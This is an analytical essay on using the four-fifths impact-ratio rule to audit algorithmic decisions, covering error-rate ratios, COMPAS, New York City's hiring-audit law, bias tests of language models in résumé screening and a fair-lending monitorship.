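The false negative rate is the complement of the true positive rate, meaning that the two add up to 100%. If one group's rate is p and another's is exactly four-fifths of p, the ratio of their complements is

(1 − 0.8p) / (1 − p).

The result depends heavily on p.

| Rate in group A | Rate in group B | Complement in A | Complement in B | Ratio of complements (B ÷ A) |
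|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 90% | 92% | 1.02 |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 1.20 |
| 90% | 72% | 10% | 28% | 2.80 |
| 99% | 79.2% | 1% | 20.8% | 20.80 |

When the rates are low, their complements are both close to 100%, so the ratio between them is close to 1. When the rates are high, the complements are small, and a moderate gap can make one several times the other. If the lower rate is exactly four-fifths of the higher, so that the pair only just passes, the larger complement is 1.25 times the smaller when the higher rate is 5/9, or about 56%. The complements of such a pair pass more easily than the original rates if the higher rate is below that level, and fail if it is above.

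The two tests also allow very different gaps in percentage points. If p is the higher rate, a test on the rate itself allows a gap of up to 0.2p, and a test on its complement allows up to 0.25(1 − p). For the cancer model, where p is 95%, the other group's true positive rate could be as low as 76% under the test on true positives, but no lower than 93.75% under the test on false negatives.

Foulds and Pan, in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, write that similar rates for a favourable outcome would "automatically" promote similar rates for the unfavourable one. This is true if similarity is measured by the gap in percentage points, which is the same for both outcomes. If it is measured by the ratio, the claim holds when the favourable outcome is rare but fails when nearly everyone gets it. In the Boston hair tests, for example, the ratio was 0.99 for passing and 4.7 for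 testing positive.

The 1978 agencies avoided the ambiguity by naming the selection rate as the figure to compare. For error measures, the choice depends on the software. One of dalex's five checks compares true positive rates, and one of Aequitas's ten compares false negative rates, so the cancer model would pass the dalex check and fail the Aequitas one.

### How the level of the rate changes the verdict

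Raghavan and Kim compare two employers whose verdicts would reverse if an auditor looked at rejection rates instead of hiring rates. The first hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, which fails the four-fifths rule, but it rejects 98% and 98.5%, a ratio of 1.01. The second hires 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants, which passes, but it rejects 10% and 27%, a ratio of 2.7.

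Error rates vary at least as widely as hiring rates. For example, suppose two fraud-detection models are each tested on 10,000 honest customers from each of two groups.

| | False positive rates | Customers wrongly flagged | Ratio | Extra people flagged in the second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1% and 2% | 100 and 200 | 2.00 (fails) | 100 |
| Model 2 | 40% and 49% | 4,000 and 4,900 | 1.23 (passes) | 900 |

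At a false positive rate of 1%, the upper limit of 1.25 allows 25 extra people per 10,000. At 40% it allows 1,000.

An improvement to a model can therefore turn a pass into a fail. Suppose a model misses 20% of the cancers in one group and 24% in another, and a new version misses 2% and 4%. Both groups are far better off, and the gap has halved from four percentage points to two, but the ratio has risen from 1.2 to 2. Foulds and Pan note that equal error rates attract less criticism than equal outcomes, because a developer can bring error rates closer together by making the model more accurate. That is a good reason to compare error rates, but a test of their ratio can penalise that improvement.

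*Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless recommends ratios unless the application gives a specific reason to use differences. In its example, a model that predicts reoffending has false positive rates of 2% for Black people and 1% for white people. The difference is only one percentage point, but among people who do not reoffend, Black people are twice as likely as white people to be labelled high-risk.

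Yeh and colleagues note that the relative difference between two rates equals the gap in percentage points divided by the higher rate. Since no rate exceeds 100%, the relative difference is always at least as large as the gap. A 20% tolerance therefore keeps the gap to 20 points or less, but a limit on the gap does not limit the relative difference. They also tested how closely the two measures are related by drawing 1.5 million sets of random weights for simple models, using data on reoffending and on political lies. For false positive and false negative rates, models with the same gap had widely varying relative differences. For accuracy, the two measures increased almost together.

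The argument shows that differences alone can hide a large disparity between small rates, but it leaves open whether to compare the rates of errors or of correct decisions. In the reoffending example, 98% of Black people and 99% of white people who would not reoffend are correctly labelled low-risk. The ratio of these rates is 0.99, so someone who follows the advice to use ratios can still hide the fact that the false positive rate is twice as high for Black people (2% versus 1%). A guarantee that rates differ by no more than 20 percentage points is also weak when the errors are serious.

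The use of differences is no better justified. Yeh and colleagues asked five sets of researchers why they had used differences in training their models, and all five answered that earlier papers had done so.

### An audit of the COMPAS risk scores

COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, has been central to the debate about error rates since 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of its scores. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. The county used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

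COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and its developer labels 1 to 4 as low risk. ProPublica treated any higher score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It had two years of records for 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. The rates and ratios below come from its counts. A false positive is a defendant with a medium or high score who did not reoffend, and the selection rate is the share of defendants with a low score, the favourable result.

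| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants | Black ÷ white | Within 0.8 to 1.25? | Ratio of complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 41.2% | 65.2% | 0.63 | No | 1.69 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 1.91 | No | 0.72 |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | 0.59 | No | 1.38 |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% | 1.06 | Yes | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% | 0.95 | Yes | 1.10 |

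COMPAS fails on three measures and passes on two. Replacing each rate with its complement gives the same results, because none of these rates is close to 0% or 100%.

The public argument about COMPAS had the same split. ProPublica considered the software biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that the scores had similar precision for both races. Under a 20% tolerance, COMPAS fails on ProPublica's measure and passes on Northpointe's. Someone still has to decide whether the false positive rate or precision matters more.

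The tolerance also permits considerable harm on the measures where COMPAS fails. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend. At the white false positive rate, it would have wrongly flagged 421. A maximum ratio of 1.25 would allow 526, so a model could pass and still wrongly flag 105 more Black defendants than it would at the white rate.

Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, the ratio of the false positive rates rose from 1.9 to about 3. A stricter cut-off flags fewer people of both races, so both false positive rates fall, but the ratio between them can still get worse.

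ProPublica matched defendants to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a larger problem in how ProPublica put together the two-year sample, which raised the base rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. This affects precision but has little effect on the false positive rate, the false negative rate or accuracy, so the two clearest failures in the table remain after the correction. A new arrest is also an imperfect measure of reoffending because it depends on whom the police arrest as well as on who commits crimes.

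### Why different base rates pull the measures apart

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the pattern in the COMPAS scores is to be expected when groups reoffend at different rates. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When base rates differ, a model with equal precision for both groups can't also have equal false positive and false negative rates, unless it produces no false positives.

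The proof is a matter of counting. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV its precision (short for positive predictive value), and FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the model correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. With a precision of 60%, for example, there are 40 false flags for every 60 correct ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

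FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The first factor is the odds of reoffending, which the model can't change. The odds are 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, a ratio of 1.63. If precision were equal, the ratio of the false positive rates would be 1.63 times the ratio of the true positive rates. To bring the false positive ratio down to 1.25, the true positive ratio would have to fall to 0.77, which is below 0.8. So even with a 20% tolerance, no model with exactly equal precision could pass on both measures at these base rates unless it made no false positives.

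But the tolerance applies to precision as well, so a model's precision can differ somewhat between races and still pass. Suppose a model had a false positive rate of 33% and a false negative rate of 37% for both races. With the base rates in ProPublica's data, its precision would be 67% for Black defendants and 55% for white defendants. The ratio is 1.21, so this model would pass on all five measures in the table. Although Chouldechova's result rules out exact equality, the COMPAS base rates alone do not prevent a model from passing with a 20% tolerance.

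The scores for men and women come close to this hypothetical model. Allen Downey's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) gives the counts by sex for the same 7,214 people. The base rates are 36% for women and 47% for men, so the relative difference is about as large as the one between the two races.

| Measure | Women | Men | Women ÷ men | Ratio of complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 57.6% | 53.2% | 1.08 | 0.90 |
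| False positive rate | 32.1% | 32.4% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| False negative rate | 39.2% | 37.1% | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Precision | 51.3% | 63.5% | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 65.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

COMPAS's error rates differ mainly by race, while its precision differs mainly by sex. It passes all five tests for sex, though its precision ratio is only just above the limit. It fails if the auditor instead compares the share of flagged people who did not reoffend, which is 49% for women and 36% for men, a ratio of 1.34.

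ProPublica pointed out that a woman rated high risk is much less likely to reoffend than a man with the same rating, a difference that officials may overlook. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

If the base rates differ more, or the model is less precise, even allowing unequal precision may not keep the error rates within the tolerance. Suppose a disease affects 20% of one group and 10% of another, and a screening model has a precision of 20% in the group where the disease is rarer. The tolerance allows a precision of up to 25% in the other group.

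- The odds of disease are 0.25 and 0.111, a ratio of 2.25.
- There are three false alarms per correct one in the first group and four in the second, a ratio of 0.75.
- The ratio of the false positive rates is therefore 2.25 × 0.75, or 1.69, times the ratio of the true positive rates.

The false positive rates can pass only if the ratio of the true positive rates is 0.74 or less, which is below the 0.8 needed to pass. A lower precision in the first group would reduce that 0.74 limit further. The model can pass all three tests only if it is made more precise.

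Greater precision won't help if the audit also compares the share of people flagged. In each group, the share flagged times precision equals the base rate times the true positive rate, because both products give the true positives as a share of the group. The same equation holds for the ratios between groups. If the ratios for the share flagged and for precision are at most 1.25, and the ratio for the true positive rate is at least 0.8, the ratio of the base rates can be at most 1.25 × 1.25 / 0.8, or about 1.95. Here the base rates are 20% and 10%, a ratio of 2, so even a perfect model would fail, because it would flag exactly the patients who have the disease.

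An audit that requires a pass on every measure can therefore reject a model because of a difference between the groups in the population. To pass, the developer must either drop a measure or make the model's decisions less accurate for one of the groups.

### Reasons for using 0.8 beyond selection rates

Few people who apply the tolerance to error rates justify the 20% figure. The cancer study relied on its clinical leaders' agreement, and the methods paper about equivalence tests relied on comparability with other work, but neither is a reason to choose 20% over another figure.

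A formula that converted the 80% rule into a limit for each measure would be more convincing, but the introduction to AI Verify's *Veritas Toolkit* gives neither such a formula nor a reason for the threshold of 80 in its examples. The toolkit is software for assessing financial models that came out of a project by the Monetary Authority of Singapore. Its credit-scoring example sets the fairness threshold to 80, and a command-line example combines that threshold with a fairness measure set to "auto", so the user fixes the number and the software selects the measure.

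There are several possible conversions, and each preserves something different:

- **A fifth of the reference rate.** With a false negative rate of 5%, the other group's rate could differ by one percentage point. This only restates the ratio as a difference.
- **Ten percentage points.** This is what the four-fifths rule allows when the higher selection rate is 50%. For a false negative rate of 5%, it would let the other group's rate rise to 15%, three times as high.
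- **A ratio of odds.** The odds are a rate divided by its complement. For true positive rates of 95% and 80% they are 19 and 4, a ratio of 0.21. For the false negative rates the ratio is the reciprocal, 4.75, so the 0.8 to 1.25 band gives the same verdict either way. But the test is stricter than the four-fifths rule. If one group's rate is 50%, the other's must be at least 44.4%, compared with 40% under the original rule.

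The 1978 guidance gives no basis for choosing among these, because the agencies never said what harm a 20% shortfall in selection would represent. A conversion therefore has no defined amount of harm to hold constant.

The practical reasons for the original rule are also weaker here. Employers already had the records needed to calculate the ratio of selection rates, but an error rate also requires the true outcomes of the people they rejected. Raghavan and Kim therefore recommend auditing before deployment, while developers still have outcome data, and reporting precision, true positive rates and other measures of validity for each group. They don't propose a numerical tolerance for any of these measures.

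An auditor with ten measures and several groups needs some way to decide what to investigate, and a ratio of 0.8 could serve as a rough trigger, but it works poorly for error rates. An auditor using it would investigate a model that wrongly flags 1% of honest customers in one group and 2% in another, but clear a model that wrongly flags 40% and 49%.

### Limits based on the harm

A more defensible limit starts from what an error does to people. Chouldechova analyses a hypothetical sentencing policy in which high-risk defendants receive the maximum penalty and low-risk defendants the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average extra penalty for one group is

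(maximum penalty − minimum penalty) × (difference between the false positive rates).

If a high-risk label added 12 months, the 21-point gap in the COMPAS data would mean an average of 2.6 more months for Black defendants who did not reoffend than for white defendants who did not. False positive rates of 1% and 2% would produce a difference of about four days, and rates of 40% and 49% a difference of about 33 days. Yet the first pair fails the 0.8 to 1.25 test and the second passes. When every error does the same harm, the difference in average harm depends on the gap in percentage points, so limiting that difference means limiting the gap. A ratio may still be a useful clue that something is wrong with the model, which is how Yeh and colleagues use it.

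A hospital could set its limits in the same way. Suppose it screens 10,000 patients from each of two groups, and 200 in each group have cancer. It judges a missed cancer to be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary scan. If it limits the extra harm to one group from each kind of error to the equivalent of 200 unnecessary scans, it will accept up to two more missed cancers in that group than in the other, and up to 200 more unnecessary scans.

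| | Rate in the reference group | Limit based on harm | Limit with a 20% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 10% (20 missed cancers) | 11% (22) | 12.5% (25) |
| False positive rate | 5% (490 unnecessary scans) | 7% (690) | 6.25% (612) |

By the hospital's own judgement, a 20% tolerance is too lenient on missed cancers and too strict on scans. A patient or regulator who disagrees with the hospital's figures can at least see them and argue for different ones.

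If the base rates differ, the hospital still has to choose between equal risk for each patient with cancer and equal harm to each group as a whole. If cancer were twice as common in the second group, for example, equal false negative rates would mean 40 missed cancers there and 20 in the first group.

The cost of errors can be hard to estimate. For predictions of reoffending, Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false positive. Adding the costs together is also risky, because COMPAS's extra false negatives among white defendants offset its extra false positives among Black defendants. With a weight of 2.6 on false negatives, the total cost of errors per Black defendant is 0.94 times the cost per white defendant, which is well inside the band. With a weight of 15, it is 0.80, which is just inside. But a false positive harms the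 defendant, while a false negative mainly harms victims of later crimes. A Black defendant whom COMPAS wrongly flags gains nothing from its mistakes about white defendants, so each kind of error needs its own limit.

Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) build such trade-offs into the choice of the cut-off score. Their method minimises a loss function with adjustable weights to balance safety, efficiency and equity when capacity is fixed. They use a single cut-off for everyone because they consider separate cut-offs for each group a violation of anti-discrimination rules. The method is for choosing whom to flag and doesn't set an acceptable gap between groups, but its users must state how much each aim matters.

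### Percentage-point limits and equivalence tests

An organisation that can't estimate how much harm each kind of error does could set a limit in percentage points, which gives the same result for a rate and its complement. COMPAS, for example, has a 12-point gap in precision between women and men, so it fails a five-point limit whether the auditor uses the share of flagged people who reoffended or the share who did not. A five-point limit is weaker at low rates, because it would allow one group a false positive rate of 0.5% and another 5.5%, which is 11 times as high. The limit therefore has to suit the level of the rates, and where they are very low, an auditor could also limit the ratio.

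Sampling error can push a result to the wrong side of whichever limit the auditor chooses. An equivalence test deals with this by assuming that the difference between two rates is unacceptably large until the data show otherwise, whereas the usual test starts by assuming that the rates are equal. In a common version, the model passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the limits.

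For COMPAS, the approximate formula for a ratio gives these intervals for women compared with men:

| Measure | Ratio | 90% interval | Entirely within 0.8 to 1.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.99 | 0.90 to 1.08 | Yes |
| False negative rate | 1.06 | 0.95 to 1.17 | Yes |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.75 to 0.87 | No |

Precision passes if the auditor looks only at the ratio, but the data are compatible with a ratio well below 0.8. With the same rates but a tenth as many defendants, the interval for the ratio of false positive rates would run from 0.74 to 1.32. An auditor who required the whole interval to fall within the tolerance would then fail the model on this measure too, even though the ratio is almost exactly 1.

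This prevents a company from passing by testing too few people. But it also means a small hospital, or any audit of a small minority group, may be unable to demonstrate equivalence no matter how fair the model is. The auditor should report such a result as inconclusive rather than as evidence of bias.

The test doesn't supply the limits either. The hospital could apply its own by requiring the interval for the difference in false negative rates to stay below one percentage point. With 200 cancers in each group, it would have no realistic chance of passing, because even if both groups had a false negative rate of 10%, the 90% interval would extend about five points either side of zero. The hospital would need results from several thousand more cancer patients to narrow that to one point.

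## Hiring software: New York City's audit law and tests of language models

Audits of hiring software usually compare selection rates, as the federal agencies did in 1978. The agencies used the impact ratio to decide which employers to investigate. Private auditors now calculate it for employers and software vendors, sometimes before anyone has applied for a job.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for disparate impact. Wright and colleagues (2024) describe the law in *Null Compliance* as the first in the world to require companies to commission and publish such audits of commercial products. The city took the ratio from the 1978 Guidelines but left out the 80% threshold.

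### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to assess candidates for jobs or promotions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed this in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), under which a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives a software score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% therefore does not need an audit. If the employer splits the 60% equally between an interview and a work sample, the score becomes the heaviest criterion and the tool must be audited.

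DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law also doesn't cover software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. Auditors therefore don't have to decide who counts as the pool when a tool recommends the ten best matches from a website's profiles, a hard question that Raghavan and Kim raise. The pool could be everyone on the site, everyone in the industry or only the qualified, and the ratio depends on that choice. But under the law, nobody has to audit the stage that determines who hears about a job.

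For a tool that selects or rejects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as in the 1978 guidance. The auditor does this for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, which makes 23 ratios. The employer must publish the results on its website and repeat the audit every year.

An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still publish the group's numbers. In DCWP's worked example, a résumé-screening tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, or 41.2%, and 52.2% of white men, the group with the highest rate. The ratio is 0.79, and selecting one more Native American woman would raise it to 0.90. Leaving out such an unstable figure is reasonable, but the same small groups may then go unexamined every year. *What we learned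 while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) lists combinations of race and sex that make up less than 2% of the city's population.

The law sets no passing value. DCWP tells employers that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results of a ...", although other laws against discrimination still apply. In the department's second example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and 14 of the 23 ratios are below 0.8. The lowest is 0.33, for Asian women. An employer with these results could publish them and keep using the tool without breaking the audit law.

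### How the median can hide a gap

Many tools score candidates and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants. The impact ratio is a group's scoring rate divided by the highest group's rate.

Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and the employer interviews the top 20.

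| Applicants counted | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median (top 100) | 52 | 48 | 0.92 |
| Top 60 | 36 | 24 | 0.67 |
| Top 20 | 17 | 3 | 0.18 |

The employer publishes a ratio of 0.92 and interviews 17 men and three women.

The ratio also falls towards the top when scores follow bell curves. If the two groups are the same size, their scores are equally spread out, and the ratio is 0.8 at the median, it is about 0.61 for the top 10% of applicants and 0.47 for the top 1%. This is because a small difference in averages has a proportionally larger effect at the extremes.

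Using the median can also show a disparity that the employer's decisions don't produce. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women score above it, the published ratio is 0.67. But if the employer rejects only the 20 lowest scorers, ten from each group, the actual ratio is 1.

Two months before the city adopted its final rule, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* that the proposed measures for scores could not reliably detect bias. Their theoretical examples showed that the measures miss differences elsewhere in the distribution. Zannone's firm, Holistic AI, carries out such audits.

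The median has one practical advantage, which is that an auditor can combine data from employers with different cut-offs and still calculate a single figure. But an employer who already has a cut-off could easily report the ratio at that cut-off as well. Some employers have no cut-off and interview people in order of score until someone accepts the job. As Raghavan and Kim point out, a ratio at any single threshold doesn't reflect how these employers use the tool.

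### What published audits show

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one, though more than 98% of them use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

The researchers compared the results with 0.8, although the law doesn't use that threshold. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. In an earlier set of 13 reports, Wright and colleagues found that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8.

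The two figures are compatible because the 53% counts audits and the 96% counts ratios. If each of the 23 ratios in an audit had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, 61% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. So neither figure measures what share of these tools discriminates.

Neither figure can be extended to hiring software in general. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and an employer whose audit shows poor results has a reason to decide that it doesn't. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit has broken the law or has no tool that needs one.

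Even the published ratios are often unreliable. No ratio can exceed 1 under the city's definition, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits. Auditors had interpreted the instructions about the reference group differently.

A bigger problem is that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and the department doesn't allow auditors to infer the missing data. Suppose a tool selects half of the men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, but the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If they were all women it selected, the ratio would be 1.27.

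Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits of this kind for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. The lower limit was below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. This calculation deliberately assumes an unlikely extreme, that all the applicants with missing data belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants were distributed across groups like the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

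Combining data can conceal disparities too. Auditors may pool results from several employers and different kinds of job. Suppose one employer's tool selects 60% of men and 30% of women, another's selects 30% of men and 60% of women, and all four groups have the same number of applicants. Each tool has a ratio of 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) avoids this by calculating ratios separately for 1,746 positions, and reports significant racial disparities at that level.

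Without an official standard, some auditors and vendors decide for themselves whether a tool passes. One auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' sample declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Enforcement of the law

The city's department checks whether employers have met the audit and notice requirements, and it refers complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential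 violations when they reviewed the same companies. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, which sent 75% of them to the wrong place.

These problems concern compliance with the law's procedures. A low ratio does not violate the law, so even under perfect enforcement, employers could still publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool. Better enforcement would mainly increase the number of published audits.

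The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In 2026 it also gained a larger budget, a research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use (*Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026). Companies that break the law face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper.

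### The pymetrics audit and the federal warning

An audit of pymetrics, the company behind audit-AI, had used 0.8 as its standard before the city passed its law. Raghavan and Kim cite this 2021 study, by Christo Wilson and colleagues, as an example of auditors turning to the four-fifths rule because there was no established standard. The company's software recommends candidates based on how they play a set of games. The company designed it to release only models that satisfied the four-fifths rule, and the auditors concluded that it did so. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics.

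The audit gave useful evidence that the company was doing what it had promised, but it did not establish that 0.8 was a suitable limit or that the games predicted job performance. Raghavan and Kim point out that a model that chooses people at random would also pass any comparison of selection rates.

In *Select Issues* (2023), a set of questions and answers about hiring algorithms, the federal EEOC warned employers that passing the four-fifths rule might not be enough to show that a procedure is lawful. It advised them to ask vendors whether they had relied on the rule or on a standard that courts often use, such as statistical significance. It also said that an employer could be liable even if a vendor had wrongly assured it that the tool had no disparate impact.

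The EEOC also noted that developing an algorithm may produce several versions that work about equally well, and that an employer could be liable if it considered a less discriminatory version and didn't adopt it. Suppose two equally accurate models have ratios of 0.82 and 0.97. Both pass the four-fifths rule, so a developer who uses 0.8 as a design target has no reason to prefer the second. Under the EEOC's advice, choosing the first would be a legal risk.

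The EEOC removed the document from its website in 2025. The document had never been binding and said it applied existing principles, so its removal did not change Title VII or the 1978 Guidelines. But employers lost a clear official warning that a vendor's ratio of 0.81 doesn't prove that its tool is lawful.

### Language models that assess résumés

Researchers now apply the four-fifths rule to language models, which can score how well a résumé matches a job description. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) tested several general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. It compared them with Match Score, a specialised hiring model that the researchers' own company developed.

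| | Lowest ratio by race | Lowest ratio by race and sex combined |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, the best language model on race | 0.809 ± 0.040 | Below 0.8 |
| Match Score | 0.957 ± 0.060 | 0.906 ± 0.070 |

The paper describes DeepSeek R1 as just above the four-fifths threshold, but the margin of error runs from 0.769 to 0.849, so the model could be on either side of 0.8. GPT-4o's results were almost equal for men and women but differed substantially by race.

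Match Score was also the most accurate model in the test. If that holds up, it matters more than whether any model passed at 0.8, because an employer could reduce the disparity without choosing worse candidates. An independent test would be more convincing, since the company had an interest in the result. Both named language models are also well behind current ones.

The paper attributes the language models' disparities to "inherent bias", which the ratios alone can't establish. The candidates were real people of different races who also differed in experience and qualifications, which could explain some of the gap. To find out, an auditor would need to compare the models' errors for each group.

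*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) avoids this difficulty by testing each model on 24,024 pairs of résumés, one for a Black candidate and one for a white candidate. In such experiments, the two résumés match except for details that signal race, usually the name. The paper reports the difference in callback rates in percentage points, with a confidence interval, and doesn't convert it into a ratio.

That is a better choice for matched pairs, because a 20% tolerance would allow far too large a gap. Suppose a model calls back the white candidate in half of the 24,024 pairs. It could call back 2,402 fewer Black candidates with equivalent résumés and still meet the 0.8 ratio. Among real applicants a low ratio can have several explanations, but this experiment has ruled out every explanation except race. A model that rejects people because of their names is also closer to intentional discrimination,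 for which Title VII has no four-fifths test.

The researcher still has to allow for chance, but a confidence interval does this without accepting a fixed amount of discrimination. Suppose the model's answer depends on the candidate's race in 720 pairs, favouring the white candidate in 480 and the Black candidate in 240, and the gap in callback rates is one percentage point. If the white callback rate is 50%, the ratio is 0.98, well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. Yet if the model were equally likely to favour either candidate, a split this uneven would arise by chance less than once in a billion times.

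### Simulated applicants and real ones

A test with invented applicants can show that a model responds to names, but it can't predict the impact ratio among real applicants. Suppose a model ignores names and advances 50% of people with an unbroken work history and 10% of people with a career gap. If a researcher changes only the names on the résumés, the ratio for women is 1. But if 10% of the real male applicants and 50% of the real female applicants have a career gap, the model advances 46% of the men and 30% of the women, and the ratio is 0.65.

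The reverse can also happen. A model might mark down Black candidates because of their names, while the Black applicants for a particular job are better qualified on average. The two effects could cancel out, leaving equal selection rates and a ratio of 1. An employer that wants to find both problems needs both kinds of test.

*AgentFairBench* (2026) gives AI agents invented profiles whose names signal race and sex, then calculates impact ratios against the group with the highest selection rate. It describes itself as a "pre-deployment screen, not a compliance audit", because a compliance audit uses the employer's actual applicants. It also measures whether an agent asks for extra evidence about candidates from some groups more than others, which New York's audits do not. Two groups could be selected at the same rate even though one had to supply more references.

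Making the invented applicants more realistic is difficult. Raghavan and Kim explain that a test pool with the right proportions of men and women may still be unrepresentative in education, work history or anything else the model uses. A regulator couldn't solve this by building one standard pool for every vendor, because different tools require different inputs, such as video interviews or questionnaire answers.

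New York allows auditors to use substitute data, including invented data, only if there are too few real results for a "statistically significant" audit. The department hasn't defined that phrase or set standards for the substitute data. In Gerchick and colleagues' sample, 16% of the reports used such data. One auditor had generated the scores with a random-number function. With enough invented applicants, random scores will give every group a ratio close to 1, however the software would have scored real people.

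## Credit, insurance and education: the same ratio under other laws

Federal guidance on the impact ratio was written for employers, not lenders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending in general, and the Fair Housing Act adds protection for home loans, but *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* points out that the main fair-lending regulations do not mention the four-fifths rule. Many lenders still calculate the ratio, which they call the adverse impact ratio, by dividing one group's approval rate by the reference group's. The usual cut-offs are 0.8 and 0.9.

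### Why Upstart's monitor chose 0.9

Lenders rarely let outsiders describe their internal tests in public. Upstart, a US platform that uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans for partner banks, did so after the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center objected to its use of applicants' education. The two advocacy groups feared that this would disadvantage communities of colour. In 2020 they and Upstart agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

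Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) sets the cut-off at 0.90. If a group's ratio is below that and the gap is statistically significant, the lender has to look for a less discriminatory model. The gap alone does not show a violation. The firm calls 0.90 a "more conservative version" of the four-fifths rule and says that, in its experience, many financial institutions use it.

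Its main reason for being stricter than the 1978 agencies is that a credit model is easier to change than a hiring test. A modeller can drop a variable, retrain the model and measure the effect on approvals and predicted defaults. An employer that replaces a written exam or an interview can predict the effect much less well, so it needs a larger disparity to be confident that the replacement will help.

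This is a better argument than the toolkit makers offered for 0.8, because it concerns the decision itself. But it doesn't justify 0.90 in particular, because if alternatives are easy to try, a lender with a ratio of 0.93 could try them too.

The monitor also explains that it wants a cut-off so that a very small loss for one group doesn't block a large gain for another. Suppose an alternative model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. If every statistically significant loss counted, the change for women could rule out the alternative. With a cut-off of 0.90, the lender can adopt it, as it could with a cut-off of 0.80 or 0.95.

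Upstart adopted 0.90 and then added a second cut-off of its own. According to Relman Colfax's final report on the monitorship (2024), the company had developed a new way to search for alternatives, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and helps to reduce them. Citing operational costs, Upstart planned to use this method for disparities in approvals only when the ratio was below 0.80, and to use an older method between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor recommended using the new method, if it worked, for any ratio below 0.90.

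Upstart used 80% for a similar reason to the agencies in 1978, which was to limit the effort spent on scrutiny. But the agencies had to choose among thousands of employers, while Upstart was deciding how closely to examine its own model.

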